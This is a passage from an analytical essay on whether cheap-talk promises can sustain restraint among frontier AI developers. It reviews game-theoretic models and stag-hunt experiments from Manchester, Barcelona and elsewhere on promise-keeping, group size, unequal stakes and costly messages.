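Suppose one developer in five would race even against a restrained rival, because doing so brings it 10 instead of the 8 in Aumann's payoffs. The others have Aumann's payoffs. Both types gain if their rival restrains, so both promise restraint. Even a listener who trusted every ordinary developer would be only 80 per cent sure of restraint, which is too low for it to restrain itself, so it races. An ordinary developer that foresees this races too. If only one developer in twenty were a committed racer, ordinary developers could restrain, but they could have done so without the promises.

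The result concerns only which outcomes are possible, so talk might still help players settle on one of them. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, spillovers, and cheap talk*, also identify conditions under which players can communicate fully and reach efficient equilibria when only one of them has private information. Still, hidden payoffs are a more serious obstacle than the one in Aumann's story, because the listener's doubt now has a basis in fact. A preference for honesty that only breaks ties would not remove that doubt, since the committed racer gains 3 points from a successful lie.

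Pei-yu Lo, whose work Ellingsen and Östling discuss, studies a stag hunt in which players know each other's payoffs. She assumes that the players agree on what words mean and expect each other to act rationally. Her speakers always say "stag", but the players may still hunt either stag or rabbits afterwards, so a shared language alone does not guarantee cooperation.

### Where the predictions differ

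An experimenter can tell these models apart by changing when people speak, how many of them speak, or how much a successful lie pays.

| Model | Speaker has already acted | Everybody speaks at once | A successful lie pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty as a tie-breaker (Demichelis and Weibull) | Stag in the long run | Stag in the long run | No change while the game remains a stag hunt |
| Limited reasoning (Ellingsen and Östling) | Same as beforehand, if she expected to speak | Better than one speaker, unless over two-thirds are one-step hunters | No change while the game remains a stag hunt |
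| Belief where possible (Schlag and Vida) | Talk has no effect | Not modeled | No change while the game remains a stag hunt |
| Long conversation (Jamison) | Not modeled | Stag | No change while the game remains a stag hunt |
| Slightly credulous listeners (Blume) | Not modeled separately | Better than one speaker | One-way talk helps less |
| Hidden payoffs (Baliga and Morris) | Talk adds nothing | Talk adds nothing | Talk adds nothing, however small the gain |

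The models differ most on speakers who have already acted. In the tie-breaker and limited-reasoning models, a lone speaker chooses her message and her action together. She gets 9 if she promises to hunt stag and does so, and the order does not matter because her partner cannot see the hunt. In Schlag and Vida's model, the outcome depends on the order. The limited-reasoning model gives a result closer to theirs if the speaker did not expect a chance to talk. A two-step hunter would then have already hunted rabbits, and she would now say "stag" to get 8 with a literal-minded partner.

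If the payoff from lying rises, the outcome depends on whether it exceeds the payoff from joint cooperation. Raising the payoff for hunting rabbits beside a stag hunter from 8 to 8.9 leaves the game a stag hunt, but the critical belief rises to almost 99 per cent, so one-way talk in Blume's model would be less effective. At 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and talk does not produce cooperation in any of these models. In Ellingsen and Östling's model, players then truthfully announce that they will defect, because they expect their words to change nothing.

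The players do deceive each other in some other games. In one example, the speaker gets 3 by telling the truth and 4 by tricking the listener into a reply that earns the listener nothing. Speakers who think two steps ahead lie, and only listeners who think three steps ahead ignore them. Unless everybody is that sophisticated, the players coordinate less well than if they had kept silent.

### Which assumptions fit a company

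A company's dislike of lying has to come from the people who write and approve its statements. They may well dislike lying, but the chief executive who makes a promise may leave, or the board may overrule her. The tie-breaker is also less likely to matter to a company than to a hunter. A hunter whose partner ignores her gains nothing from a false promise, but a developer's promise also reaches customers, staff and investors, so a false one may be worth making even if no rival believes it. The evolutionary argument also depends on a large population playing the same game many times, and only a few companies develop frontier AI.

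The model's assumption of limited reasoning may fit AI developers, even though they employ lawyers and strategists. It requires only two steps of reasoning and describes newcomers to a game, which developers facing an unprecedented technology arguably are. The assumption that the least sophisticated players tell the truth and believe what they are told is harder to accept. A board would have to believe that its rival takes public statements literally, or thinks that others do. That is easier to believe of a stranger in a laboratory experiment than of a competitor with its own communications department.

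The goodwill in Schlag and Vida's model is plausible among chief executives who know each other. Their result on timing is less encouraging, because a developer may have ordered its chips and promised its investors rapid growth before its chief executive says anything about restraint. Her pledge would then sound like a plan, although the company had in effect already acted. Rivals cannot tell from her words whether this has happened.

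Baliga and Morris's assumption is probably the most realistic for companies, since outsiders rarely know how hard investors are pressing a developer or how far ahead its unreleased systems are. But their model leaves out scruples about making false promises, which some of the people behind a pledge may have. Scruples worth 2 points would keep a developer with Aumann's payoffs from making a false promise, since it could gain only 1 point by doing so, but they would not stop the committed racer, which could gain 3.

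## Experiments with two players

An experimenter can set the players' payoffs, whereas outsiders can only guess at an AI company's. She typically pairs volunteers anonymously, shows everybody the payoff table and pays them in cash for the points they win. In some sessions, one or both members of each pair announce what they intend to do before they choose. In others, they choose without any announcements, and she compares the sessions to see what difference the announcements make.

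Three two-player experiments bear directly on Aumann's argument, and their results conflict. In each, a participant makes a promise by announcing the efficient action. An outcome is mismatched if only one member of a pair takes that action.

### Promises from players with nothing to gain by lying

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used the stag hunt with a fixed fallback, in which a player prefers the efficient action only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that her partner will choose it too.

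The participants played 22 rounds. Those who could not talk settled on the fallback and reached the efficient outcome in 0 per cent of the last 11 rounds. One-way talk raised this to 53 per cent, and two-way talk, in which both players made announcements simultaneously, raised it to 90 per cent.

Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that two-way talk works better than one-way talk in a stag hunt because each player's promise reassures the other. He contrasts this with a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In that game, players coordinated 95 per cent of the time with one-way talk and only 55 per cent with two-way talk, because two speakers can each insist on their own favorite, whereas neither player in a stag hunt has to give way.

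One-way talk became less effective as the participants gained experience. Cooper and colleagues published only the last 11 rounds, but Charness obtained the earlier ones, in which one-way talk produced the efficient outcome 65 per cent of the time. A likely reason for the decline is that keeping a promise was barely worth the risk. A speaker needed to be more than 80 per cent sure that the listener would cooperate to make keeping it worthwhile, and in those early rounds listeners who heard a promise cooperated 82 per cent of the time.

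These results look bad for Aumann, but his argument does not clearly apply to a game in which a defector gains nothing by lying.

### Promises from players who gain by lying

Clark and colleagues therefore ran the fixed-fallback game alongside one that satisfies the spillover condition. In their spillover game, a player who took the fallback got 900 if her partner cooperated and 700 if he did not.

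| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Fallback, partner cooperates | Both take fallback | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-fallback game | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 80% |
| Spillover game | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 700 | 87.5% |

Clark and colleagues ran the experiment at the University of Manchester, with 160 volunteers in eight sessions. They held four sessions in 1994 and repeated them in 1996 to check the results, which held up. Each volunteer played one of the games for ten rounds, against a different person each time. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer and then saw each other's answer. Under the instructions, they did not have to do what they had announced. Volunteers earned £8.20 on average for less than an hour, when bar work in the city paid about £4 an hour.

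| | Fixed fallback, silent | Fixed fallback, two-way talk | Spillover, silent | Spillover, two-way talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome | 2% | 70% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Mismatched outcome | 30% | 13.5% | 27% | 47% |
| Average points per round | 684 | 886 | 649 | 638 |

The averages in the bottom row follow from the payoffs and the frequencies above them. Without communication, people played the two games in much the same way and mostly took the fallback. Communication greatly improved coordination in the fixed-fallback game but helped far fewer pairs in the spillover game.

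Participants made promises about equally often in both games, 85.5 per cent of the time with the fixed fallback and 81 per cent with spillovers. When both players had promised to cooperate, individual players kept the promise in over 96 per cent of choices with the fixed fallback, compared with under 50 per cent with spillovers. Both players kept their word in 137 of 148 such agreements with the fixed fallback and in 32 of 130 with spillovers.

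Some people who broke a promise had a good excuse, because their partner had just announced the fallback. These cases made up 75 per cent of broken promises in the fixed-fallback game but only 26 per cent in the spillover game, where most broken promises came after the partner had promised to cooperate.

Clark and colleagues conclude, mostly rightly, that their results support Aumann's explanation. But Aumann's claim that an agreement gives the players *no* information is too strong, even for the spillover game. Participants in that game cooperated about 50 per cent of the time after mutual promises and about 28 per cent after any other pair of announcements. Mutual promises therefore gave players some information, but far too little to make a player 87.5 per cent sure that her partner would cooperate.

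### Why a half-believed promise can do harm

In the spillover game, a player who keeps an agreement that her partner breaks gets nothing, while her partner gets 900 points. The published percentages imply that participants kept their word 129 times after mutual promises, and that their partner did not in 65 of those cases. A player could expect about 496 points from keeping her promise and about 799 from breaking it.

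Without communication, so few people cooperated that few pairs were mismatched, with one player cooperating and the other not. Talk raised the share of cooperative choices in the spillover game from 19 to 42 per cent, close to the even split at which mismatches are most common. If people who cooperate 42 per cent of the time meet at random, about 49 per cent of pairs will be mismatched, and Clark and colleagues observed 47 per cent. Talk therefore persuaded more people to cooperate, but partners' choices matched only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

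Talk more than tripled the rate of efficient outcomes in the spillover game, but average earnings fell slightly, from 649 to 638 points a round. Anyone could have secured at least 700 by always taking the fallback. Talk mainly moved points from people who kept their promises to people who broke them, which the rate of efficient outcomes alone does not show.

### A promise that nobody wants to fake

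Clark and colleagues also ran two extra sessions of a game in which nobody gains by making a false promise. The fallback paid 900 if the partner took it too but only 700 if the partner cooperated, so a player who planned to take the fallback wanted her partner to know it. Mutual cooperation still paid 1,000, and a lone cooperator still got nothing. The critical belief, meaning how sure a player must be that her partner will cooperate before cooperating has the higher expected payoff, was only 75 per cent.

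When both players had promised to take the efficient action, 84 per cent of choices honored the promise. But only 48.5 per cent of announcements were for the efficient action, and participants used talk mainly to agree on the fallback.

Players had good reason to announce the fallback. A player who kept her word after mutual promises could expect about 840 points, because some partners broke theirs, compared with about 895 after both players announced the fallback. Mutual cooperation yielded only 100 points more than the fallback equilibrium, which was too little to make up for the occasional betrayal. Clark and colleagues estimate that promising would have become the better announcement if that equilibrium had yielded less than about 850 points. A credible promise is therefore not enough, since players must also expect the gain from cooperating to outweigh the remaining risk.

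### One-way promises on paper

Charness had already run his experiment at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona when he learned of the Manchester study. In his main treatment, one member of each pair, the speaker, marked on a slip of paper which action she intended to take. The experimenters delivered the slip to the other member, and then both chose. Everybody received a slip and an identical pen, so nobody could see who the speakers were. His instructions allowed speakers to choose either action, whatever they had marked.

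The volunteers played ten rounds, with new partners and roles each time. Charness divided them into groups of six and drew partners only from within a group, which let him treat each group as a separate observation. The volunteers did not know about the groups and could not identify a partner they had met before.

He used three versions of the stag hunt, all of which satisfy the spillover condition. If both players cooperated, each got 90 pesetas, about 60 US cents. If both took the fallback, each got 70. If only one cooperated, the other got 80. Only the lone cooperator's payoff varied between versions, from 50 pesetas to 10 to nothing. The version that paid the lone cooperator nothing uses Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten.

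These payoffs give critical beliefs of 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8. Charness gives 5/6 for the version that paid a lone cooperator 10 pesetas, but the two possible losses in that version are 60 and 10 pesetas, so the fraction is 60/70, or 6/7.

Speakers promised to cooperate in 315 of 330 pairings and kept 296 of those promises, or 94 per cent. Listeners who received a promise cooperated 297 times, also 94 per cent. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 86 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in sessions of the same games without communication.

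The risk to a lone cooperator made almost no difference when players could make promises. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 84 per cent of the time when a lone cooperator received 50 pesetas, 88 per cent when she received 10 and 86 per cent when she received nothing. This result counts against models in which one-way talk becomes less effective as the game becomes riskier. Without messages, the share of efficient choices fell from 40 to 35 to 29 per cent as the risk rose, but the groups varied too much for Charness to be sure that the trend was real.

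He says these results clearly refute the view that a promise loses all credibility if it might be self-serving. He is right about his participants. In all three versions, a speaker who intended to take the fallback would have gained from a false promise, yet listeners had good reason to believe what they read.

### Whether the participants felt bound by their written word

People may have kept these promises because they had put them in writing. Charness tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which speakers used the same slips of paper. Each player earned 90 pesetas if both cooperated and 70 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator earned 10.

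Speakers promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairings, or 79 per cent, but kept only 7 of those promises. Listeners cooperated after only 6 of them. Overall, 10 per cent of choices were cooperative, and two pairs reached mutual cooperation. Speakers were evidently willing to break a written promise when they stood to gain.

The control is less decisive than it seems, because the incentive to break a promise differed greatly between the two games. If a speaker's promise persuaded the other player to cooperate, breaking it gained her 30 pesetas in the dilemma but lost her 10 in the stag hunts. The dilemma shows that a written promise creates no strong obligation, but a mild reluctance to break one could still have helped in the stag hunts, where speakers had much less reason to do so. Charness accepts that people may mind breaking a written promise more than one sent by computer.

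### Speakers who had already acted

Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that Aumann's argument is convincing if a player has chosen her action before she speaks. He used the version that paid a lone cooperator 10 pesetas. The speaker filled in her decision sheet before she received a slip on which to indicate what she had chosen. Everybody knew she had already decided.

In 147 of 180 pairings (82 per cent), speakers still claimed to have cooperated, but only 84 of those claims (57 per cent) were true. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 38 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the same game when speakers made their promises first.

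Results varied widely between the six groups in Charness (1998), *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*. Each group had 30 pairings. Two groups reached the efficient outcome 30 and 29 times, while the others reached it 5, 4, 0 and 0 times, so no group was close to the average of 38 per cent. Most listeners either always followed a claim of cooperation or never did. Of the nine who wavered, eight moved from trust to distrust over the rounds.

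This treatment also gives the most direct measure of how many defectors lie, because each speaker chose her action before describing it. Speakers had taken the fallback in 95 pairings, and in 63 of them, about two-thirds, they claimed to have cooperated. Aumann's argument implies that nearly all defectors would make this claim, so Farrell and Rabin were right to suspect that people lie less than theory predicts. But defectors still lied far too often to make the claim credible enough. Speakers had cooperated in 47 per cent of all pairings, and a claim of cooperation could have raised a listener's confidence from 47 per cent to 6/7 only if fewer than 15 per cent of defectors had made it.

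Defectors were more honest when they had nothing to gain by lying. When Charness ran the fixed-fallback game with the original order, speakers chose the fallback 23 times and had announced it in 20 of those cases. The comparison is imperfect because some of these speakers may have decided after speaking, but it fits the idea that many people tell the truth when they lose nothing by it.

Charness found that the results with reversed order differed significantly from those with promises first, but in his strictest test he could not distinguish them from the results without messages. He had only six groups in the reversed-order treatment, and he concedes that a test which counts each group as one observation may be too weak to detect a real difference. His result therefore does not show that a message had no effect when the speaker had already acted.

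Talk did reduce mismatches, from 37 per cent of outcomes across his silent sessions to 18 per cent. Speakers who admitted to taking the fallback helped reduce them, since both players took it in 32 of 33 such cases. Players earned an average of 72 pesetas a round, up from 59 in silence, but a player could have guaranteed 70 by always taking the fallback.

### Why Manchester and Barcelona got different results

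Charness ran further sessions in Barcelona with the same payoffs as the Manchester spillover game. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 84 per cent of the time, compared with 18.5 per cent in Manchester. The payoffs alone therefore cannot explain the low rate in Manchester.

He also used the payoffs of the fixed-fallback game, and his results reversed the Manchester ranking:

| Payoffs | Manchester, two-way talk by computer | Barcelona, one-way talk on paper |
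|---|---|---|
| Fixed-fallback game | 70% | 72% |
| Spillover game | 18.5% | 84% |

The Barcelona speakers did worse with the fixed fallback because more of them announced that they would choose it. All 120 announcements in the spillover game were promises to cooperate, compared with 100 of 120 with the fixed fallback. The incentive to be honest made promises a little less common but also a little more reliable, with speakers keeping 97 of the 100.

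One difference between the experiments is that only one player spoke in Barcelona, while both did in Manchester. Charness suggests that simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret when both players have a motive to mislead. A listener in Barcelona only had to judge whether the speaker expected to be believed. In Manchester, each player both made and heard a promise, so she could wonder, as Alice does in Aumann's story, whether the other player had taken hers seriously.

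Other experiments give this explanation some support. Ellingsen and Östling describe a stag hunt run by Burton, Loomes and Sefton in which one-way talk produced the efficient outcome 52 per cent of the time and two-way talk only 34 per cent. That contradicts the results of Cooper and colleagues, and also Ellingsen and Östling's own model, at least when most players are sophisticated. In *Communication in Games*, Agranov compares the stag hunt experiments in which both players have the same payoffs and finds that one-way messages are highly effective, while the effect of two-way messages varies more between studies. But two-way talk cannot be harmful in itself, because it worked well in Manchester when the fallback was fixed.

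The medium may also have mattered, because marking paper with a pen might feel more like giving one's word than pressing a key does. The prisoner's dilemma control rules out only a strong version of this effect, and nobody in these experiments compared paper with computers while keeping everything else the same.

The volunteers probably differed too. Without communication, 35 per cent of choices in Barcelona were cooperative, compared with 19 per cent in the Manchester spillover game. People who start out more willing to cooperate need less persuading, and they have more reason to expect others to keep a promise. In his working paper, Charness called it "suspiciously convenient" to attribute the contrast to different populations, but he thought different beliefs about other people could explain much of it. He reached no firm conclusion about the cause in either version of the paper.

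His small groups may also have contributed. A habit of keeping promises can spread quickly among six people who keep meeting one another, even if they don't know they are meeting the same people. In Manchester, each player met ten different people, and a good experience with one partner affected how she played with the next only through her own expectations.

Clark and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of the spillover condition in the Manchester comparison. The spillover game gives defectors a reason to lie, but it also has a higher critical belief than the fixed-fallback game, 87.5 per cent rather than 80. A player who was 85 per cent sure that her partner would cooperate should therefore have cooperated in the fixed-fallback game but not in the spillover game, even if she thought promises equally honest in both.

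I would expect the higher threshold to account for only part of the gap, however.

When players could not communicate, they behaved similarly in the two Manchester games even though the thresholds differed. In Barcelona, once speakers could make promises, cooperation rates were almost identical across thresholds from 67 to 87.5 per cent.

### Whether it paid to believe a promise

The conflict looks less puzzling if one compares how often people kept their promises with how sure a player needed to be of the other player. The Manchester figures in the table cover choices made after both players had promised, and the Barcelona figures cover the speakers' promises.

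| Game | Critical belief | Promises kept | Did trust pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, fixed fallback | 80% | 96% | Yes |
| Manchester, spillover | 87.5% | 50% | No |
| Barcelona, lone cooperator gets 50 | 67% | 96% | Yes |
| Barcelona, lone cooperator gets 10 | 86% | 96% | Yes |
| Barcelona, Aumann's payoffs | 87.5% | 89% | Barely |
| Barcelona, Manchester spillover payoffs | 87.5% | 89% | Barely |
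| Barcelona, lone cooperator gets 10, speaker acts first | 86% | 57% | No |
| Barcelona, prisoner's dilemma | No belief is enough | 10% | No |

Across the three Barcelona stag hunts, speakers kept 94 per cent of their promises, so listeners generally did well to trust them. Because listeners did so, speakers earned more by keeping a promise than by breaking it. In the Manchester spillover game, players kept only about half of their promises, so their partners did well to ignore them, and a player who expected to be ignored had no reason to keep her promise. In both populations, expectations about promises were self-fulfilling, which is theoretically possible in a stag hunt.

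A single player could not have changed the Manchester outcome by being more honest. She would have given up about 300 points each time she kept her word after mutual promises, and her partners would have had to see most other people do the same before trust became worthwhile. Even if players had kept 80 per cent of their promises instead of 50, believing them would still have been a mistake.

The success in Barcelona was also more fragile than it looks from the 94 per cent figure. With Aumann's payoffs, speakers kept 79 of 89 promises. A listener could expect about 80 pesetas from believing a promise and about 79 from ignoring it. If speakers had broken two more promises, ignoring promises would have earned listeners more on average.

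Those payoffs are in money, but Ellingsen and Östling warn that players may care about other things. Someone who enjoys cooperating, or dislikes letting a partner down, needs less confidence in the partner to cooperate than the table implies. This could help explain why listeners followed promises so readily when they stood to gain only a peseta.

Three groups of six played Aumann's game with promises, and two reached the efficient outcome in all 30 of their pairings. Every broken promise came from the third group, where speakers kept 19 of 29. A listener in that group would have earned about 77 pesetas a round by taking the fallback and 59 by trusting the speaker, although Charness writes that believing a promise paid in every group. Listeners there still cooperated after 25 of the 29 promises.

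## Group size, unequal stakes and observation of past conduct

The volunteers in Manchester and Barcelona met one partner at a time, had the same stakes as that partner and knew nothing of the partner's past conduct. Frontier AI has several developers, some would give up more than others by slowing down, and each can see part of what its rivals have done. Experiments suggest that larger groups and unequal stakes both make promises less effective. Seeing a partner's past conduct usually helps, though in a stag hunt it may help less than a promise does.

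### How each extra rival raises the bar

Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if everyone restrains, because a single racing developer can build the hazardous system. With Aumann's payoffs, each developer gets 9 if all of them restrain, and one that restrains while any other races gets 0. A developer that races gets 8 if all its rivals restrain and 7 otherwise. The critical belief is still 87.5 per cent, but it is now the belief that *every* rival will restrain.

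Speakers in Barcelona kept 94 per cent of their promises. If each rival keeps its word at that rate, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* do so is 0.94 to the power *n*.

| Rivals | Chance that all keep their word | Average payoff from restraint | Average payoff from racing | Honesty needed from each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 8.46 | 7.94 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 7.95 | 7.88 | 93.5% |
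| 3 | 83% | 7.48 | 7.83 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 73% | 6.61 | 7.73 | 97.4% |
| 8 | 61% | 5.49 | 7.61 | 98.3% |

A developer facing two rivals still does better by showing restraint, though by less than a tenth of a point, while a developer facing three does better by racing. A level of honesty that is just enough to sustain restraint among three developers is therefore too low among four.

Even three developers may be too many. The 94 per cent rate is an average over three versions of the game, and in the version with Aumann's own payoffs, speakers kept only 89 per cent of their promises. At that rate, the chance that two rivals both keep their promises is 79 per cent.

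Rivals may keep or break their promises together, which the independence assumption ignores. AI developers watch the same news, deal with the same governments and often raise money from the same investors. If three rivals always acted alike, the chance that all three kept their word would stay at 94 per cent. If no two ever broke a promise at the same time, it would be 82 per cent. Independence gives 83 per cent, so it is nearly the most pessimistic assumption. Restraint would be worthwhile among four developers if the three rivals acted alike at least 41 per cent of the time and independently otherwise.

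In Barcelona, one group accounted for every broken promise in Aumann's game. A player who could see a few rounds of her group's history would soon have known whether its members kept their promises.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats the 94 per cent as fixed. Speakers in Barcelona kept their word largely because they expected one listener to follow them. A developer with three rivals can make the same calculation, conclude that restraint is not worthwhile, and become more likely to break its own promise. Its rivals can foresee this and trust it less.

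Group size also affects the motive for making a false promise. In *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, Cox, de Geest and colleagues study a game in which players can encourage others to contribute by exaggerating how much a contribution will return. In theory, a larger group contains more people to persuade, but any one message is less likely to change their decisions, so the temptation to exaggerate doesn't simply rise or fall with the number of players.

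### Nine players and one weak link

Economists have studied larger groups mostly with the minimum game, also called the weak-link game, in which everybody's payoff depends on the least cooperative member. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran it without communication in 1990 and found that groups typically failed to reach the efficient outcome.

In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) repeated the game with groups of nine and then added messages. In each of eight rounds, every player chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each level of effort cost her 10 cents, and each level of the group's *lowest* effort earned her 20 cents. Each player got $1.30 if all nine chose 7 and $0.70 if all nine chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got $0.10.

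The risk is lower than in Aumann's game. If the others choose only between 7 and 1, a player should choose 7 once she is more than 50 per cent sure that nobody will choose 1. But there are eight other players, and if they decide independently, she needs to be about 92 per cent sure of each.

Four groups played in silence. About 80 per cent of the players chose an effort level of 7 in the first round, but in three of the four groups one person chose 1, and effort then fell quickly. No silent group ended with a majority choosing 7.

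In eight other groups, every player announced a number before each round, and the computer showed how many people had announced each one. After the round, players learned only the lowest choice, so they knew that somebody had let them down but not who. By the end, a majority was choosing 7 in six of these eight groups. Members of the eight groups earned an average of $7.60 over the eight rounds, compared with $4.44 in the silent groups. Anyone could have guaranteed $5.60 by always choosing 1.

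Talk worked unevenly across groups, which these averages do not show. One group chose 7 unanimously in every round. Two others failed, and the worse of them earned less than any silent group. Many of its members had presumably paid for effort that was wasted because someone else chose a low number. In the failed groups, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number.

Talk made little difference at the start. About 80 per cent of players again chose 7 in the first round, and 86 per cent of those who had announced 7 kept their word. At that rate, a player whose eight companions had all promised 7 had only about a 30 per cent chance of seeing them all choose it. Talk helped as the groups kept talking and playing. Blume and Ortmann suggest that players were using the messages to negotiate, and half of the players changed their message at least once.

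They also regard promises in the minimum game as not self-signaling, because a player is never worse off if the others raise their effort, whatever she plans to do herself. On this reading, their results count against Aumann. But the game does not fully satisfy the spillover condition, because a player who chooses 1 gets $0.70 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by deceiving them. A player who chooses 4 gains if the others raise their choices to 4, but gains nothing more if they go up to 7. The groups of nine thus had weaker reasons to lie than the pairs in the Manchester spillover game, where talk helped much less.

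When a group plays only once, talking beforehand helps less the larger the group is. Feltovich and Grossman (2015), in *How does the effect of pre-play suggestions vary with group size?*, had groups of between 2 and 15 people play a single round of a game in which a joint project succeeded only if enough of them contributed. Everybody wrote a suggestion for what the group should do, and the computer broadcast one of them at random. Suggestions raised cooperation and earnings, but the benefit fell sharply as group size increased. It also fell when the computer broadcast everybody's suggestion, so the decline was not just due to most members going unheard.

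The two studies are compatible, because Blume and Ortmann's groups also gained little from talk in the first round of the minimum game and needed several more rounds to benefit. AI developers can repeat their pledges as often as they like, but they may not be able to recover from several failed rounds of restraint.

Larger groups may also struggle to replace promises with enforcement. Detemple and Kosfeld find in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* that larger groups have more difficulty setting up institutions that punish defectors or enforce cooperation.

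### Restraint by enough players instead of all

One racing developer may not be enough to undo the others' restraint. Blume and Ortmann also ran a median game, in which payoffs depended on the middle of the nine players' choices, so a single holdout could not drag the group down. Talk raised the share of players who chose 7 in the first round from 29 to 54 per cent. By the end, a majority chose 7 in seven of the eight groups that could talk and two of the eight that could not. The median game used a different payoff table and students from a different college, so one cannot attribute every difference between the two games to the holdout's role.

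The odds change a great deal if restraint can succeed despite one defector. If three of four developers are enough, a developer that restrains needs at least two of its three rivals to do the same. If each rival keeps its word 94 per cent of the time, the chance of that is 99 per cent. But a developer that expects all three rivals to restrain can now race without spoiling the result. *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* (Spiller and Bolle, 2017) places the stag hunt, in which everyone must contribute, at one end of this family of games. It places the volunteer's dilemma at the other end, where one contributor is enough and each player hopes it will be someone else.

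People seem more willing to contribute when they are needed. In *Critical Mass in Collective Action*, Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2023) varied the size of the group and the share of members who had to contribute. A higher requirement made individuals more likely to contribute, so much so in small groups that the project succeeded more often when it needed more contributors. This advantage disappeared in larger groups. The table above holds honesty constant, so it omits this response and may understate the chances of coordination among three or four companies that each know they are indispensable.

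A developer can know that its own restraint is indispensable only if it knows how much total restraint is enough. Suppose several developers have promised exactly the amount needed to prevent a disaster in which each would lose 10 points, and any one of them could gain 2 points by breaking its promise. If the threshold is known, a developer that expects the others to keep their promises will keep its own, because breaking it would gain 2 points and lose 10. Now suppose nobody knows the threshold, and a single breach raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. The expected loss from a breach is then 1 point, which is less than the 2 points gained, so the developer breaks its promise even if it fully trusts its rivals.

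The disaster is equally bad with or without uncertainty, but uncertainty turns a game of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. This matters for AI because nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be, or how weak its safeguards must be, to cause a catastrophe.

The people who make a company's decisions also answer to others inside it. Iris et al. (2015) divided participants into teams, each of which elected a delegate by secret vote. The delegates played a game in which everybody lost money if total contributions fell short of a threshold, and each delegate split the earnings evenly with the team. Delegation slightly reduced contributions. Messages from teammates, which delegates were free to ignore, reduced contributions significantly because delegates tended to follow whichever teammate suggested the smaller contribution. If chief executives behave the same way, the board member most reluctant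 to accept restraint will have disproportionate influence.

### Unequal stakes

In Aumann's game, both players gain 2 points by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, tested what happens when one player gets all the gain. In her symmetric game, the efficient outcome paid each player $9 and the fallback equilibrium paid each $7. In the asymmetric game, the efficient outcome paid one player $11 and the other $7. The total was still $18, but the second player took a risk by cooperating and gained nothing over the fallback.

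She recruited 136 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific in spring 2024. They played 15 rounds with changing partners, and she analyzed the last five. The table shows how often pairs reached the efficient outcome.

| | No talk | One-way talk | Two-way talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| All gains to one player | 2% | 27% | 28% |

In the symmetric game, one-way talk raised cooperation by 70 percentage points out of a possible 80. Agranov describes this as an 88 per cent increase, meaning 88 per cent of the possible rise. With unequal gains, talk produced only about a quarter of the possible rise.

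With one-way talk in the asymmetric game, both players did what the message had announced in at least 80 per cent of cases, so broken promises were not the main cause. But far fewer speakers proposed the efficient outcome than in the symmetric game, where 92 per cent did. The share was 48 per cent when the speaker gained nothing from that outcome and 38 per cent when she stood to gain. The player who stood to gain may have thought it pointless, or a little shameless, to ask.

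An extreme division of this kind leaves open how well talk works when both sides gain but one gains less. Agranov proposes paying the players $7.10 and $10.90 as a next step. Aumann's payoffs suggest that unequal gains make joint restraint harder to reach, even when the total gain is unchanged. If joint restraint paid developer A 8.5 and developer B 9.5 instead of 9 each, B would need to be only 82 per cent sure that A would restrain, but A would need to be 93 per cent sure that B would. Because both have to restrain, A's higher threshold determines how hard agreement is to reach. If A's payoff fell to 8, A would have to be completely certain.

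The symmetric game also helps explain why two-way talk failed in Manchester while one-way talk succeeded in Barcelona. Agranov used the same payoffs, platform and kind of participant for both forms of talk, and one-way talk still worked much better. Both players proposed the efficient outcome in only 62 per cent of two-way exchanges, and they generally cooperated only when both had proposed it. The difference suggests that having two speakers can itself make coordination harder, though its size is uncertain because each treatment had about 20 people.

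### Silence when talking costs something

Participants in most of these experiments had to send a message and paid nothing for it. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, made messages optional and, in some sessions, charged for them. They used the fixed-fallback game with the same payoffs as in Manchester. Their 250 participants played 40 rounds in pairs, with random rematching.

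| Cost of a message | Promised to cooperate | Cooperated | Cooperated when neither had spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% | Too few cases |
| 10 points | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| 100 points | 11% | 76% | 72% |
| 300 points | 5% | 28% | 23% |

Having the option to make a costly promise helped cooperation nearly as much as making one. When talking cost 10 points, most people stayed silent, yet they kept cooperating almost as often as those who could talk for free.

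This is close to what Hurkens predicted. Nobody would pay 100 points and then take the fallback, so paying would show that a player means to cooperate. Because both players can pay, each can take the other's silence as a sign that she thinks the payment unnecessary. At a price of 300 the argument fails and the message is useless, because cooperation gains a player only 200 points over the fallback. Most players took the fallback at that price.

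When speaking cost a moderate amount, participants did not take silence as a sign of distrust, even in the first round, although Blume and colleagues admit that doing so would have been sensible.

When messages were free and one partner sent none, fewer than half of the players cooperated. The evidence is thin because almost all of these cases involved the same three people, one of whom had poor eyesight and struggled with the buttons. Still, it makes sense that silence looks worse when speaking is free. A press release costs an AI company very little, so if it stays silent when its rivals have all pledged restraint, they are unlikely to assume that it just considers a pledge unnecessary.

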